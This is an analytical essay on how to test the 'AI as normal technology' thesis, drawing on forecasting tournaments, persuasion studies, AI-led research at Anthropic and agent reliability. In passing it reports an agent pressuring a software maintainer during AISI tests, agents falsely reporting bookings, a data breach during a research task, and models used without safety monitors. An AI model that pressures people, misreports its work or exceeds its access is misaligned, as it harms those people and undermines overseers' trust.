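The joint authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution holds up, and its model needed little help, both sides were too cautious. The result could still favour the side that considered it more likely, but probably only modestly. A proof doesn't need patients, laboratories or customers, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in mathematics without giving up their view of medicine or business.

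Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. This makes their thesis easier to test than the "almost tautological" version in their guide. But a government that waits for strong AGI before deciding who was right will be too late to prepare, so it needs earlier signs of which classification is correct.

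The joint authors said they were working on metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance, but they don't appear to have published a joint set as of early December 2026. The closest alternative is Narayanan and Kapoor's own plan to track what agents can do in particular fields. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they propose turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for this purpose.

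### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor have made two predictions that researchers can test without strong AGI. Both follow from their belief that trained people already perform nearly as well as chance allows.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that it would not outperform teams of humans with simple automated tools.

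On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus is a website where people put probabilities on future events, and the cup's questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) had reported that forecasters on the site gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that cup.

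This was impressive, but it doesn't refute the prediction. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, they compete as individuals, and many answer only a few of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis of earlier tournaments, reports that a bot built on an ordinary Claude model ranked 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring cup, but also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

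Metaculus runs a better test, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of ten leading bots. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so lucky guesses on these 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for every season. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

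| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots improved a lot between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but they haven't beaten the professional team in any season. The best individual professionals are also still slightly ahead of the bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

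Metaculus warns against treating the spring result as a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish one. If scores vary as much as they did in the spring, a season of about 100 questions has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of five points. Detecting a two-point lead equally well would take about 650 questions. A season or two would therefore probably be enough to detect a "meaningful" lead, but detecting a small one could take years.

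A different test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is correct, and the institute lists the same caveat. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

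Profits are harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers used a bot to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The bot must have forecast better than many of the people it bet against. But it could also look for mistaken prices in far more markets than a person has time for, and nobody suggests that it was always betting against a trained team.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly survived. An optimist about AI would also expect a tie in 2026, on the way to a bot victory, so the tie doesn't strongly favour either view. The next two years should be much more informative. In July, Alexander estimated that the best bots scored about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the professionals 36, and that bots were improving by 0.9 points a month. On that trend, bots would catch up in about six months and be well ahead a year after he wrote. If their scores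 instead level off near the professionals', that would be good evidence of a limit near the human level. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, says he has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

The prediction's wording could still make the result hard to judge. The prediction is about geopolitics, but both tests include other subjects. Metaculus includes sport and company news, while many ForecastBench questions come from economic and financial data, which favor systems that can look up a lot of numbers. A bot team could therefore win overall but lose on questions about elections. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, or whether a frontier model counts as a "simple" tool. One forecaster at the AI company Mantic already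 treats his firm's bot as another professional on his team. If the human team may copy the bot, the bot can hardly beat it. A fair test would report geopolitical questions separately and specify in advance which tools the humans may use.

Even a clear win for the bots wouldn't settle whether AI is better at every kind of forecasting. Politicians often want to know how a policy would change an outcome, not just what the outcome will be. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

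### Persuasion

The other prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The self-interest condition is important. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an earlier study in which a model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without being tricked, so the study provided little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

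Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

But someone who gives money to a cause she has come to care about isn't clearly acting against her own interest, so the main condition of the prediction hasn't been met. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded this kind of evidence 14 months before the study appeared, so they didn't change the terms afterwards.

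Their reason for the prediction looks weaker, though. They thought trained people were already close to the limit in persuasion. If AI can raise almost three times as much money as professionals, the professionals were nowhere near the limit for that task. The limit might be much lower when people have something to lose, because they become more careful. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

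Researchers could test this directly without hurting anyone. They could offer participants a sure £10 or a gamble worth £5 on average, have either an AI or an experienced salesperson argue for the gamble, and reimburse any losses at the end. If the AI persuaded many more people to take the gamble than the salesperson did, it would meet the condition on a small scale. Results with larger stakes would matter more, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment in which a chatbot persuades people to give up their savings. Researchers may have to rely on evidence from fraud cases instead, where it is hard to find a fair comparison with human fraudsters. The agent that pressured a software maintainer during AISI's tests failed to persuade him, but one refusal is very weak evidence about a general ability.

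Narayanan and Kapoor have another way to discount evidence against their view, because they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. If an AI won an argument because it was willing to continue for six hours, they might not count it as better at persuasion, though the distinction would probably not matter to the person it persuaded.

### AI research done by AI

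The most important dispute is about what happens when AI does AI research, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Even if the true August figure was only half as high, the increase over six months would still be large.

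It is less useful for choosing between the two sides than it looks. "AI as Normal Technology" predicted a gradual increase in the role of automation in AI development, and the joint authors all expected automation of some parts of research to leave other parts as bottlenecks. A simple calculation shows why. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go faster by a factor of:

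speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Share of work that AI does instantly | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |

At 26%, even perfect automation makes research only about a third faster. The formula may overestimate the speedup, because people spend time supervising Claude and experiments take time to run. It may also underestimate it, because cheap AI labour lets a company try ideas it would otherwise have skipped. But it shows that the share must be very large before the fast and slow views predict clearly different results.

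The pace of progress is therefore better evidence than the share. But when Anthropic counted its doubling threshold as met in November, it relied partly on models it hadn't built yet, and METR's estimate of the pace was too uncertain to confirm a doubling. Even a confirmed doubling could come partly from more computing power or more staff. To attribute the doubling to AI, researchers would have to compare the pace with and without AI's help while keeping computing power and staff the same.

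In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are few, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the pattern fits the formula. If AI does the engineering quickly but people still have to decide which results to believe, that judgment becomes the bottleneck.

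The main disagreement is over how easily AI will acquire such judgment. If progress in coding carries over to the rest of research, the remaining human share of the work could shrink quickly, and the speed-up would rise steeply as that share neared zero. If judgment depends on experience that models can't get from more computation, AI's share could stall at 70% or 80%. The most informative observation would be the pace of progress after AI leads most of the work. If AI led 80% of the work at a company and progress was still only twice as fast as in 2025, that would be strong evidence for the slow view. Progress that became four or five times as fast and stayed there for a year would be strong evidence for the fast view.

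Much faster progress on software and mathematics would make Narayanan and Kapoor's concession relevant, but part of their position would still be defensible. Whether hospitals and factories also changed faster would be a separate test.

Outsiders may struggle to see any of this, because the companies hold the data and can redact reviews. Neither side of the joint authors' main disagreement can check the evidence for itself. All the joint authors think that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they want information about trends in capabilities to reach the public quickly.

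### Everyday work and harm

Some of the most useful observations would come from ordinary jobs. An agent that learned on the job would need less correction each month, as a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that language models already learn efficiently from examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. They doubt that one breakthrough will make such learning work everywhere. A reader of the joint statement asked a useful question about this, which was whether an AI could handle complicated travel bookings after ten examples instead of 10,000.

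A company could give the same administrative job to an agent and a new employee for three months, have a manager correct both, and count how often each repeats a corrected mistake. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within one game, and METR's time horizons come from separate tasks, so neither measures whether an agent gets better at a particular job over time. If agents improved as fast as new employees in many different jobs, that would strongly support the proto-AGI label. It would also weaken the ordinary-technology label somewhat, because firms could adopt such agents without redesigning their work around the agents' weaknesses.

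Reliability is another test, though success would be much more informative than failure. Both sides said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't dependably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of dependable booking by then is 40% on the fast view and 10% on the slow one. Success would favor the fast view by a likelihood ratio of 4, while failure would favor the slow view by a ratio of only 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%). In his debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

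A convincing demonstration would need many attempts, because an unreliable agent is almost as likely as a reliable one to produce an impressive video of one successful booking. The main concern is occasional serious failures, such as booking a flight to the wrong city or reporting a booking the agent never made, rather than minor ones such as choosing a slightly inconvenient flight. To be 95% confident that serious failures happen less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without one. To be equally confident that they happen less than once in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000.

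Better evidence on the hazard label would start with measurements of uplift, the added ability people get from using a model. Repeating the novice laboratory trial with current models and several hundred people in each group could strengthen or weaken the case for the label. A separate trial with trained biologists would be more relevant to new weapons.

Evidence of serious harm outside tests is also missing. The Medicare breach happened during an ordinary research task, but the Australian government rated its impact as low. If criminals used AI to shut down hospitals in several countries, few people would still argue about whether the hazard was real. A lack of disasters is weaker evidence, because it could mean either that the models aren't very dangerous or that companies have kept the dangerous ones behind safeguards.

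An unplanned experiment on this question may soon begin. If freely downloadable models are as close behind the best private ones as Kapoor and Narayanan think, attackers will eventually have something like Astra's hacking ability without OpenAI's monitors or classifiers. A sharp rise in successful attacks on hospitals, schools and utilities would then be evidence against relying on resilience. If attacks stayed level because defenders had used the same models to fix their systems first, the estimated risk would fall, though the ability would be just as hazardous where systems had not been fixed.

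Some of the observations in the table affect more than one label, but each appears where it would matter most.

| Label | Would raise it | Would lower it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-AGI: learning on the job | Agents learn many different jobs from a few corrections, as new employees do | Agents keep repeating corrected mistakes despite saved notes | Good learning within a prompt or a game; little evidence over months |
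| Proto-AGI: unsupervised everyday work | Thousands of real errands with almost no serious failures | Serious failures persist as models improve | Unproven, and both sides expect failures to continue for now |
| Ordinary technology: AI research | AI leads most research, but progress accelerates only modestly | Progress stays several times faster for a year or more because of AI | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August; the size of any acceleration is uncertain |
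| Ordinary technology: limits on ability | Bots level off near professional forecasting teams | Bots clearly beat those teams on geopolitics, or trained persuaders at getting people to act against their interests | Forecasting is close to even; AI raises more donations, but nobody has shown the self-interest condition |
| Hazardous technology: uplift | A large trial with current models shows a clear gain in dangerous skills | Large trials with novices and experts find little or no gain | Only a small trial with models from mid-2025 |
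| Hazardous technology: harm outside tests | Attackers or unsupervised agents cause severe damage | Attacks don't increase after models like Astra become freely downloadable | Real break-ins, but no known severe damage |
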